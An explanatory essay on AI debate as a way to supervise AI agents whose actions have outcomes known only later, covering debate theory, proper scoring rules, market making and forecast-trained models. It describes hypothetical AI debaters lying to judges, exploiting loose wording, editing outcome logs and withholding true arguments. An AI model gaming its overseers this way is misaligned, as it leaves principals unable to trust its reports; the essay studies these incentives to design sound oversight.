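# AI debates about forecasts that can be checked only after the AI has acted

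## What a debate about an action's consequences can settle in advance

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a human or AI judge picks the winner. The judge's verdict supplies the reward for training both systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests debating proposed actions as well as questions. People can settle a disagreement about a contract's wording by reading the contract, but they cannot check what an action will cause until someone has acted, and often not for some time after that.

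Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's database has to move it to a new server. The agent can migrate the database tonight (action A) or wait for the weekend (action B). Either action succeeds if the system runs without an outage until the end of the month. The true chance of success is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Two debaters discuss the choice, with Alice arguing for A and Bob for B. The principal, a person or body, chooses the action and sets the debaters' rewards. Neither the debaters nor the principal know the true chances for certain.

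### The debate game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, since neither has to defend a position it thinks is false. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The argument matters for training, but afterwards the systems can give their answers without debating.

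Irving and colleagues' argument that debate favours the truth rests on one claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose Alice tells the judge that a full backup of the database exists when none does. Bob points to the empty backup folder, the judge looks, and Alice loses. If she expects this, she has a reason not to lie. Bob needs to refute only one of her points, so a short exchange between strong debaters can stand in for the enormous tree of arguments they might have had. Irving and colleagues accept that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting is an empirical question, and they list reasons why it might not be, such as people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe.

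The theoretical support comes from an analogy with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that debate can settle any problem in this class if the debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power, even though the judge can do only quick checks. For example, in a debate about a million-step simulation, Alice states the system's final state and its state at the halfway point. If her final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, Bob again picks a side, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can compute to find out who was lying.

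### Where the reasoning stops for forecasts

A debate depends on the judge being able to check its last step. Debaters may show the judge evidence that the judge has not seen, such as one pixel of a large image, but only if that evidence cannot be faked. Irving and colleagues give a coin toss as the limiting case, since two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge likewise cannot check the outcome of tonight's migration until the end of the month. Alice can insist that the system will stay up and Bob that it will go down, but until then neither can show that the other is wrong, because there is no outcome to check their claims against.

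Debaters can still argue about how likely an outcome is. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can defend that ignorance as justified. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated it. A debater could therefore answer "0.5" and defend it with the backup, the test results and the record of earlier migrations, all of which the judge can inspect tonight. Because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, Irving and colleagues ask for experiments before anyone relies on this approach.

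Systems that act in the world get only a few lines in the 2018 paper. Such a system must take each action before it can work out the next, so it needs a separate debate for each one. In a migration of forty commands, this helps a little, because the debaters can use the results of the first nine commands when they debate the tenth, but they have no such results when they debate whether to start at all.

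The halving protocol also breaks down when the simulated process is random, because Alice can choose random outcomes that each look plausible on their own. Suppose that after the migration the load on the new server goes up or down by one unit each day, each with probability 1/2, and that Alice wants the judge to believe the server will soon be nearly idle. She claims that the load will be four units lower after four days and eight units lower after eight. Bob knows this is far-fetched, but the protocol makes him challenge one half of the period, and whichever half he picks, Alice claims a steady fall there too. After three halvings the judge faces a claim about a single day, such as "the load fell by one unit on the sixth day". The load falls on half of all days, so the judge finds nothing wrong with the claim and Alice wins, even though the probability of her whole path is (1/2)^8, or 1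 in 256.

In a case this simple, Bob could object that eight falls in a row look nothing like fair coin tosses. Irving and colleagues consider this kind of reply, in which an honest debater points to a quantity that evolves implausibly, but doubt that one is always available. Bob could also describe a second plausible path that leads to the opposite conclusion, but a dishonest debater could use the same move against a fair sample. A third option is to write the random numbers into the question, which makes the process deterministic again, so the theorem holds. Irving and colleagues expect that real systems could not learn to play the resulting game, especially in a chaotic environment, and they leave the problem open.

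### What later debate theory assumes about the world

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that stops Alice from choosing the noise. At each step she states a probability instead of a result. Independent copies of the two debaters then each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. If the result is no higher than Alice's stated probability, the event counts as having happened. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so Alice cannot control it. In the server example, she must state a probability of 1/2 for a fall on each day, so she gets her eight falls one time in 256. If she states 0.99 instead, Bob stops the debate, and the judge samples the disputed step repeatedly and checks whether the average is close to 0.99.

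Over a long process, tiny errors in each step's probability can add up to a completely different conclusion. The proof therefore assumes that the process is "K-Lipschitz", meaning that if every probability is off by at most some small amount, the final probability is off by less than K times that amount. The judge's work grows with the square of K. The constants are also large, and the current protocol has the judge draw millions of samples of the disputed step even when K is 1.

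Samples are hard to obtain for a forecast. They come from what theorists call an oracle, a source that answers questions on demand, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend it to cover real-world data and observations as well as human judgement. But nobody can sample what will happen to this database after tonight until it happens, and then there will be one outcome, not millions. The judge can sample substitutes, such as trial migrations on a copy of the database or the opinions of human raters. The paper's own example uses raters. Alice puts the chance that a human would find a certain study flawed at 3/4, Bob objects, and she wins if the share of raters who find it flawed is close enough to 3/4. This establishes what raters think, but the protocol cannot establish whether they are right about the future.

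The theory of 2025 and 2026 has mostly gone after a different weakness. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many pieces so that both sides know an error exists somewhere and neither can find it, which the literature calls the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by letting Bob answer with probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob puts a probability on each, and Alice picks one to pursue and declares Bob's number too high or too low. Her reward depends on the size of the error and on whether she got its direction right. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot overturn the conclusion. (The authors revised the paper in July 2026, after finding that the original definition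 of stability had introduced an error into the main theorem.)

Bob's probabilities express his uncertainty about questions that already have a yes-or-no answer, so the debate is not a forecasting contest, though it resembles one. The last round compares his probability with a human judgement that can be obtained today. The model represents this judgement as a fixed function, so the same question always gets the same answer.

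In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) keep that assumption and get stronger guarantees from it. In their protocol, Alice states answers to her sub-claims, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to single errors or picks a sub-claim to pursue at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers on some question support her, when at most half do. She has then misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, and if Bob picks at random among her supposed supporters, he has at least a one in four chance of choosing a misreported one. If she instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single error would remove her majority, so Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. Honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol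 that treats human judgement as a black box can use substantially fewer queries.

Their measure of sensitivity is the inverse of the smallest error rate per sub-claim that can overturn the conclusion. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority and n for a conclusion that needs all n sub-claims to be true. Many arguments that an action will succeed have this second form. If tonight's migration works only when twelve things all go right, the sensitivity is 12, and Bob's guaranteed chance of picking the false sub-claim drops to one in twelve. With several layers of sub-claims, these chances multiply, so the debate has to run many times.

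*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge has to read very little of a debate. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. But this result applies to problems whose answer follows from the input, and a judge can't determine whether an outage will happen next week by reading more of the transcript.

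### Choosing between two actions on checkable evidence

A principal who cannot weigh the arguments may still be able to rely on one side having more of them. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study two well-informed agents who argue for different courses of action before a principal who knows less. Each agent wants only to win. The arguments are verifiable, meaning that the true state of the world limits which ones an agent can make. The principal announces a rule for picking the winner in advance.

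In one example, a politician wonders whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, must each submit four historical cases, and the politician has time to check only those eight. Both economists can always find four, so the cases alone prove nothing. But the politician can add an arbitrary preference unrelated to wages, such as for countries with seven letters in their name. The economist with more cases to choose from can meet this preference more easily, so the politician can tell which economist has more.

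Asking for sets of four cases magnifies the difference. If one side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, the first can form 35,960 different sets of four and the second only 70. Heckett and Conitzer let the politician "highlight" about half a percent of all possible sets at random, prefer highlighted sets to others, and choose the winner at random when both sides submit a highlighted set. Some rule of this kind picks the right economist with at least 99.99% accuracy if each economist knows which cases the other has.

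Without that knowledge the guarantees are weaker. The principal can rank all possible arguments at random and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The chance of a wrong verdict is then the share of arguments held by the side that should lose. The two authors construct a case in which no rule makes the error shrink faster than in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' numbers of arguments. They also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Calculating the error of a given rule is easy.

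Their formula also applies to the database. Suppose the company's logs hold forty past migrations on weeknights, of which twenty ran cleanly to the end of the month, and forty at weekends, of which ten did. If each debater submits one clean case, the random ranking picks the wrong side a third of the time. If each submits four, Alice has 4,845 possible sets and Bob has 210, and the error falls to about 4 percent. So a debate tonight can settle quite reliably which action has the better record, but not whether tonight resembles the nights in the logs. The better action also doesn't always have more arguments behind it. A new and superior migration tool would have no record, so a rule based on the number of precedents would count against it.

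### The verdict and the outcome

For some purposes, the main attraction of debate is that it can be judged before the outcome is known. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares proposals for safe advanced AI by diagramming what influences what in each. Its example for debate is a system that advises on the best way to a healthy climate 100 years from now. In principle, the user could follow the advice for a century and then decide whether to reward the system, but that is probably too slow for training, and a century of bad advice would be very harmful. In a debate, the user listens to two systems and immediately rewards the more convincing one. Everitt and colleagues note that the winning answer is not guaranteed to be correct. In their diagram, the reward depends on the user's judgement and not on what later happens to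 the climate.

The principal may have to do without the outcome in the climate case. In the database case, the outcome (what the principal observes after the action and can use to score the forecasts) arrives within weeks and is easy to record, so there is little reason to ignore it. But the verdict and the outcome can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. If the judge correctly sides with Alice, because a 0.5 chance of staying up is better than 0.25, an outage still follows half the time. If the judge wrongly sides with Bob, the system still stays up one time in four, and the verdict then looks correct. A single outcome is weak evidence about a single debate. The principal can learn much more from many forecasts, especially with a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects the highest payment when it reports its true probability.

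Delay is the most obvious obstacle. The debaters must be rewarded when the judge reaches a verdict, but the information that would justify the reward may not arrive until the end of the month or, for a climate forecast, until everyone involved has died. If the action is irreversible, the information also arrives too late to correct the choice.

Waiting for the outcome does not stop a forecast from influencing it. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the prediction, it may bankrupt the company, and the system then receives full reward for accuracy. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If Bob warns of an outage and the company assigns an engineer who prevents it, Bob's forecast looks worse than it was. The action can also change what the debaters were forecasting.

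Some outcomes can never be observed. Once the agent has migrated tonight, nobody will see what would have happened had it waited. The 0.25 was true in the example, but the logs won't show it, so Bob could have told the judge 0.9 for the weekend and no later observation would have contradicted him.

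## Writing the forecast and paying the debaters when the outcome is known

If the agent migrates tonight, the principal will know by the end of the month whether the system stayed up, and can pay the debaters accordingly. Before the agent acts, the principal has to decide exactly what the debaters are forecasting and how their pay will depend on the result.

### Wording the forecast

Nobody can score Alice's claim that "migrating tonight is safe", because at the end of the month she and Bob can still disagree about whether it was. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, a paper on paying people for forecasts, assumes that someone can later verify the facts "with little controversy". The wording of the forecast has to make that assumption true. For the database, it might read:

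> If the agent starts the migration before midnight tonight, the new server will answer at least 95 percent of test queries within two seconds in every ten-minute interval from 06:00 tomorrow until midnight on the last day of the month. An outside monitoring firm sends the queries and keeps the log. An employee of the firm reads the log on the next working day and declares the result. A return to the old server counts as a failure. If the agent does not start tonight, or if the firm's own equipment fails for more than an hour, the forecast is void and neither debater gains or loses anything.

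This forecast specifies an event, a date, a source of evidence and a resolver (whoever declares the result), and it lists the cases in which it is void. Suppose the forecast were only "the system will have no outage this month". On the 12th, the new server becomes so slow that each query takes a minute and customers give up. The company's status page lists this as "degraded performance", so Alice claims that there was no outage and collects. Or the migration fails overnight, the agent restores the old server before anyone starts work, and it runs without trouble for the rest of the month. Alice collects again because the system had no outage. Bob can exploit the same wording by claiming that a two-second interruption no customer noticed was an outage.

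Loose wording is harmful even if nobody disputes the result, because an honest debater has to forecast what the words literally cover. If Alice knows that slowdowns don't count, her honest probability for the literal event may be 0.7. A principal who thinks the words mean "the migration works" will then wrongly conclude that she gives the migration a 0.7 chance of working.

The resolver must be something neither debater can influence. If the agent that performs the migration also keeps the log, and it runs on the same model as Alice, then editing the log may earn more than any argument. The debaters must also be unable to influence the rule for voiding forecasts, and that rule must not depend on how the event turns out. Suppose the log is stored on the new server, and half of all outages destroy it. Tonight's migration then leads to a recorded success with probability 0.5, a recorded failure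 with probability 0.25 and a void forecast with probability 0.25. Two thirds of the forecasts that resolve are successes, so a debater paid only for those does best by saying 0.67, although the true chance of success is 0.5.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability r and an outcome x (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) into a payment. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a rule strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief has a lower expected payment. There are infinitely many such rules. The two best known are:

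- the Brier score, S(r, x) = −(x − r)²
- the logarithmic score, S(r, x) = log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not

If Alice gives a probability of 0.5 that the system stays up during tonight's migration, her Brier score is −0.25 whatever happens. If Bob gives 0.25, he gets −0.56 when the system stays up and −0.06 when it goes down. Some papers add 1 so that the score lies between 0 and 1, and others multiply it by a positive constant, but neither change affects which probability is best to report.

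The proof that honesty is best under the Brier score takes three lines. Call the score without its minus sign the loss. If the true probability is p and the debater reports r, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= p − 2pr + r²
= p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The second term, (r − p)², is the squared error of the report. It is zero when the debater reports p and positive otherwise, so any dishonest report raises the debater's expected penalty. In the example above, Bob's 0.25 adds 0.0625 to his expected penalty.

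The first term, p(1 − p), is the loss that remains even for a debater that knows the true probability, because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for migrating tonight, 0.1875 for waiting until the weekend, and 0 for anything certain. This term does not depend on the report r, so a debater that cannot influence the event or the choice of question can ignore the term.

A debater that can choose its questions has a reason to prefer predictable events. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster who wants a low average loss, and whose average is now p(1 − p), should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. If Bob's average loss is 0.1875, he should skip every event with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, including tonight's migration. The same preference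 also causes trouble when a forecast can change the outcome or the principal's choice of action.

The logarithmic score splits in a similar way. Its expected loss is the entropy of the event (1 bit for tonight, 0.81 bits for the weekend, using logarithms to base 2) plus a penalty that is zero only for an honest report. It differs from the Brier score mainly for probabilities near 0 or 1. Frongillo and Kash (2012) point out in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that a forecaster who gives an event probability 0 gets a score of minus infinity if it happens. If a migration has a 1 percent chance of destroying the data and a debater says 0.1 percent, the expected penalty under the logarithmic score is about 70 percent as large as the penalty for saying 50 percent when the truth is 60 percent. Under the Brier score, it is less than 1 percent as large. A principal who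 worries about rare disasters therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, perhaps with a limit on how close to 0 or 1 the debaters may go.

Two strictly proper rules can rank the same two wrong forecasts differently. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a true probability of 0.7 and reports of 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score favours 0.51, which is slightly closer to 0.7, while the spherical score favours 0.9. Both rules reward honesty, but they penalise errors differently, so which forecast counts as more accurate depends on the rule the principal chooses.

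All these rules come from one construction, which Frongillo and Kash extend to many other problems of getting someone to reveal private information. It starts with any strictly convex function G(p), which sets what an honest forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects to earn. A forecaster who reports r receives the height of the tangent to G at r, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. If the forecaster believes p but reports r, the expected payment is the height of that tangent at p. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting p. With G(p) = −p(1 − p), this gives the Brier score.

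A careless way of averaging can ruin a proper rule. Sempere and Lawsen examined the score used on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two public forecasting sites. Forecasters there keep a forecast standing, and the site averages its Brier loss over the time until the question closes. If the event happens early, the question closes early, and the first few days make up the whole score. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. The expected loss from reporting r during those two weeks is 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r², which is smallest when r is about 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10 percent does best by saying 74 percent. For a 1 percent event that can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation gives 88 percent. (The paper prints 99.86 percent, apparently through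 a slip in the arithmetic.)

An outage settles a question about outages at once, but a month without one settles it only at the end. Dividing the score by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length removes the distortion. The principal also has to wait until the end of the month to pay, when either result could have come in. Sempere and Lawsen quote a CSET-Foretell user who was forecasting whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The user remarked that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, while a "no" would come only years later, when the points would no longer matter. A principal who pays in the middle of the month for questions already resolved gives the debaters the same reason to ignore the chance of a month without an outage, because only outages can have resolved a question by then.

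### Whom to pay

The principal could pay the judge for the accuracy of its final probability. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used this design in an experiment with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions tested understanding of science-fiction stories, and each had one right answer and one wrong one. Two debaters who had read the story each defended an assigned answer. The judge had not read it and saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. After each round the judge stated a probability and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

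log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Under a logarithmic score, the expected gain from another round equals the information it brings, measured in bits. So the judge should go on only while expecting at least a twentieth of a bit. For a judge at 0.8, that means expecting to end up about as certain, on average, as a judge at 0.82.

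Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates, and in 74 percent of conversations with a single expert who argued for the right answer only half the time. Their stated probabilities were fairly reliable overall, though too high when they were very sure. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. The judges earned an hourly wage and the scores counted only towards places on a leaderboard, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave if their pay depended on their scores.

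Michael and colleagues knew the answers, so they could compute the scores as soon as a debate ended. For a forecast, the principal would store the judge's final probability and apply the same formula at the end of the month. This gives the judge a reason to be accurate but gives the debaters much less of one. In the experiment, each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability on that debater's side, regardless of which answer was correct. Alice would therefore want the judge to end with a probability of 1 on her side, whatever the true chance was. The outcome would affect her only indirectly, because a judge who is scored on accuracy is harder to fool.

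Alternatively, the principal could ask each debater for its own probability and pay each one a Brier score. Each would then expect most from an honest report, as long as it could not affect the outcome. But the debate would serve no purpose. Bob would earn nothing by exposing a mistake in Alice's argument, and neither would earn anything by showing the judge evidence. The principal would get two numbers without tested reasons for either. (The principal can mix rewards for accuracy with rewards for winning the verdict, which raises questions of its own.)

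A third possibility is to pay each debater for how far it moved the judge towards the outcome, using Hanson's market scoring rule. Under this rule, anyone may change the current probability. Once the outcome is known, whoever changed it receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. The old probability is already fixed, so each reporter maximises its payment by maximising the new score, and with a proper scoring rule this means reporting honestly.

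In a debate, the current probability would be the judge's. Suppose the judge starts at 0.4 that tonight's migration will succeed. Alice shows that every test passed, and the judge moves to 0.8. Bob points out that the tests used only a tenth of the data, and the judge moves to 0.6. Alice then discloses that the replacement hardware failed in a similar migration last year, and the judge moves to 0.5. With the Brier score, the payments are as follows.

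| Step | If the system stays up | If it goes down | Expected, if the true chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice moves the judge from 0.4 to 0.8 | +0.32 | −0.48 | −0.08 |
| Bob moves the judge from 0.8 to 0.6 | −0.12 | +0.28 | +0.08 |
| Alice moves the judge from 0.6 to 0.5 | −0.09 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Total | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.01 |

Alice expects to gain from her last step even though it weakens the case for the action she was defending. The event's uncertainty, p(1 − p), appears in both the old and new scores and cancels out, so each debater expects to receive exactly the amount by which it reduced the judge's squared error.

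The intermediate scores also cancel, so the total depends only on the judge's starting and final probabilities. In effect, each reporter pays off the previous one, and the sponsor pays only for the overall improvement. With a logarithmic rule and a starting probability of 0.5, the sponsor's total payment is at most the principal's rate for one bit, however long the debate lasts.

Hanson's reporters set the probability themselves, but a debater can only choose arguments and hope that the judge reacts sensibly. Suppose the judge's probability is 0.6, Bob believes 0.5, and his only remaining argument would make the judge overreact and drop to 0.3. Bob expects to lose 0.03 by making the argument, so he withholds it, even if it is true and relevant.

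Hanson notes in the same paper that the argument for honesty does not account for the effect of one report on later ones. Suppose the judge's probability is 0.5, which Alice knows to be right. She presents a misleading test result that moves the judge to 0.8, and she loses 0.09 on average. Bob believes the result, adds supporting points and moves the judge to 0.9. Alice then reveals the flaw, the judge returns to 0.5, and she expects to gain 0.16 for the correction. Her expected net gain is 0.07, which comes from Bob's loss. Hanson answers that if the process settles, so that nobody expects further changes, the final probability should be the one each participant would report honestly. A debate with a fixed number of turns may end before it settles.

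This tactic may have been used on an election betting market in 2017. Sempere and Lawsen report that an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that year showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election on the site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was worthless could have bought at the lowest price. The firm denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who investigated the poll thought the people behind it mainly wanted to fool the press.

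Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives a reason to use the logarithmic rule for forecasts that depend on an action. It is the only market scoring rule in which a bet on one event given a second event leaves the probability of the second unchanged. With this rule, a debater could change the stated chance of an outage given a migration tonight without changing the stated chance that the agent migrates tonight.

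### Predicting the judge instead of the outcome

A proposal with a similar name, *AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020), instead rewards correct predictions of what a human will believe. In this variant of debate, one AI model, here called the predictor, states what a human will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, then presents whatever argument will move the human furthest from that prediction. These steps repeat until the predictions stop changing. After training, people keep only the predictor.

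Hubinger compares this to a prediction market in which a trader can influence the event being traded. Such a trader profits most from the action that moves the event's true probability furthest from the current price. If the price remains stable when traders can act this way, it must already reflect everything they could do. In his proposal, the event is the human's belief and the actions are arguments. A stable prediction should therefore be what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument, not only the two most persuasive positions, as in a debate.

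This arrangement can score the predictor without waiting for the outcome, but it can't correct the human's mistakes. If the human would end up 90 percent confident in tonight's migration after hearing everything, the predictor gets the highest score for predicting 0.9, whether the true chance is 0.9 or 0.5. Under Hanson's rule, the scores depend on how the migration turns out. Hubinger accepts that, as in debate, false arguments may convince the human more easily than true ones, and hopes to reduce the problem by letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect how they worked.

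The proposal also depends on what Hubinger calls myopia: each model optimizes only its reward for the current step. An adversary that plans ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger counts this requirement as an advantage over debate, in which a system may plan within the current debate but not beyond it. He thinks it is easier to detect whether a system plans beyond the current step at all than how far ahead it plans.

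A commenter on the post questions how much such a system could do. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. A debate can settle this in a few rounds by repeatedly halving the list, as with the million-step simulation. In market making, the human has no reason to trust a claim about half the list and would have to see every addition.

Holmes (2024) later built a small version of the idea in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, with openly available language models playing the roles. It left out the training steps, so it does not test whether the method leads to true answers. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version in which language models trade claims with an automated market maker until the price settles. The settled price reflects what the traders jointly believe, so its accuracy depends on how accurate their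 beliefs are.

### Letting the closer forecast win

Declaring whoever gave the forecast closer to the outcome the winner is an improper rule, meaning it can reward a debater for misreporting, even when closeness is measured with a proper score. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.6, both debaters know it, and Bob reports 0.6. If Alice also reports 0.6, they tie, and a coin toss gives her a 50 percent chance of winning. If she reports 0.61, she is closer whenever the event happens, so she wins 60 percent of the time.

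Bob can reply with 0.62, Alice then has the same reason to go higher, and neither has a reason to stop until both report 1. At that point they tie again, and a debater who lowers their report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 40 percent chance. So two debaters who both know that the chance is 0.6 end up telling the principal that the event is certain to happen.

Debaters who disagree have similar incentives. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and the other reports 0.9. If the first forecaster reports 0.8, they win only if the event does not happen, which they believe has a 20 percent chance. If they report anything above 0.9, they win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80 percent chance. Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games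 on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and what other entrants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Forecasters have less incentive to distort their forecasts when there are more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities and competed with 30 others for a place in the top three, under the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus. With five questions, the forecaster reached the top three 13.5 percent of the time by forecasting honestly, 16.2 percent by distorting one forecast, and 17.3 percent by distorting two. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting one forecast was much smaller.

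Prizes for relative accuracy also discourage forecasters from explaining their reasoning, which would be a serious defect in a debate. A tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize drew very few forecasts in its first round, and the organisers required each participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. Participants still knew that sharing their findings would lower their expected share of the money. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on at most 21 percent of the questions they forecast. One leading forecaster said that sharing less was the better strategy.

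Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly best. Such a competition has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must do just as well as the honest one. Their remedy is a lottery. With two debaters, Alice's chance of winning the prize is

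½ + ½ × (Alice's Brier score − Bob's Brier score)

If the true probability and Bob's report are both 0.6, Alice has a 50 percent chance of winning with an honest report and a 42 percent chance if she reports 1. Honesty is strictly best because her chance of winning rises linearly with her own score and she cannot affect Bob's. A proposed extension to several independent questions holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

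Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used the lottery, and they think organisers dislike picking winners at random. Human competitions award a single prize partly because it attracts attention and saves the trouble of many small payments. Neither reason applies to AI debaters, since a training process can assign any number as a reward. A principal can therefore avoid these distortions by rewarding each debater with its score instead of naming a winner.

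### How much one outcome reveals

Under a proper scoring rule, debaters do best on average by reporting their honest probabilities, but any single payment depends mostly on luck. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.6, Alice says 0.6, and Bob says 0.5. Alice's Brier score is better than Bob's by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it doesn't. So Bob gets the better score 40 percent of the time, even though his probability is wrong.

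The average difference is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 in Alice's favour, and its standard deviation is about 0.098. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by the square root of n. It therefore takes 384 questions for the expected difference to equal two standard errors, and even then the observed difference will be smaller than that about half the time. After 25 questions, Bob still has about a 27 percent chance of being ahead.

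The number of questions needed to tell two debaters apart at two standard errors is n = 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the true probability, one debater reports it exactly, and d is the other's error. The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the Brier loss, is small for predictable events, so those events reveal good forecasters faster. Larger errors are also detected faster. If the true probability is 0.6, detecting an error of 0.3 takes only about 43 questions, while detecting an error of 0.02 takes 9,600. The lotteries add noise. Alice beats Bob in each one with probability 0.505, so the principal would need about 40,000 questions for the same confidence.

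The questions also have to be independent. If the company migrates 400 databases on the same night to servers in the same building, one power cut decides all 400 outcomes, so together they carry little more information than a single outcome. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can reliably find the best forecaster without some such restriction. Their proof uses the extreme case, in which the events are copies of each other.

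Srinivasan and colleagues try to get more information out of each outcome. They attribute the distortions in winner-takes-all contests to noise in the outcomes. They prove that, for a broad range of distributions, honest reports form an equilibrium if the organiser can score forecasts against the true probabilities. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, their method scores each forecaster against the best available combination of the other forecasters' predictions, with weights fitted to the outcomes of the other questions. Suppose an event with a true chance of 0.05 happens. A forecaster who said 0.06 scores badly against an outcome of 1 but well against a combined estimate of 0.04. On data from real forecasting contests, these scores predicted performance on new questions better than the usual scores did.

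The method would need many forecasters, because with only two debaters it would compare Alice with an estimate built from Bob's forecasts alone. Its theory also assumes that the forecasters' errors are independent given the true probability. Copies of a single AI model, trained on the same data, are unlikely to meet that condition.

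## What has been learned from training and testing on resolved forecasts

Telling two similar debaters apart can take hundreds of questions, and a principal who has to wait a month for each answer will learn slowly. Using past events is faster. If the company migrated another database last March, it already knows whether that system stayed up until the end of the month. It can show an AI model only what people knew on the night of the migration, ask for a probability, and score its forecast immediately with a proper scoring rule.

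Researchers have trained language models on resolved forecasts since at least 2025, mostly using political and economic news. In the training experiments below, a single model forecasts without an opponent or a judge, so they test the effect of rewarding a model based on outcomes but not the effect of debate.

### Training on events that have already happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, gave the model the news headlines from before that date, and rewarded its forecast according to its Brier score. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because on a second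 pass it would already have learned how the events turned out.

They then trained a version on 100,000 additional machine-written questions and combined seven of its forecasts per question. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the combined forecasts had a Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, the frontier benchmark.

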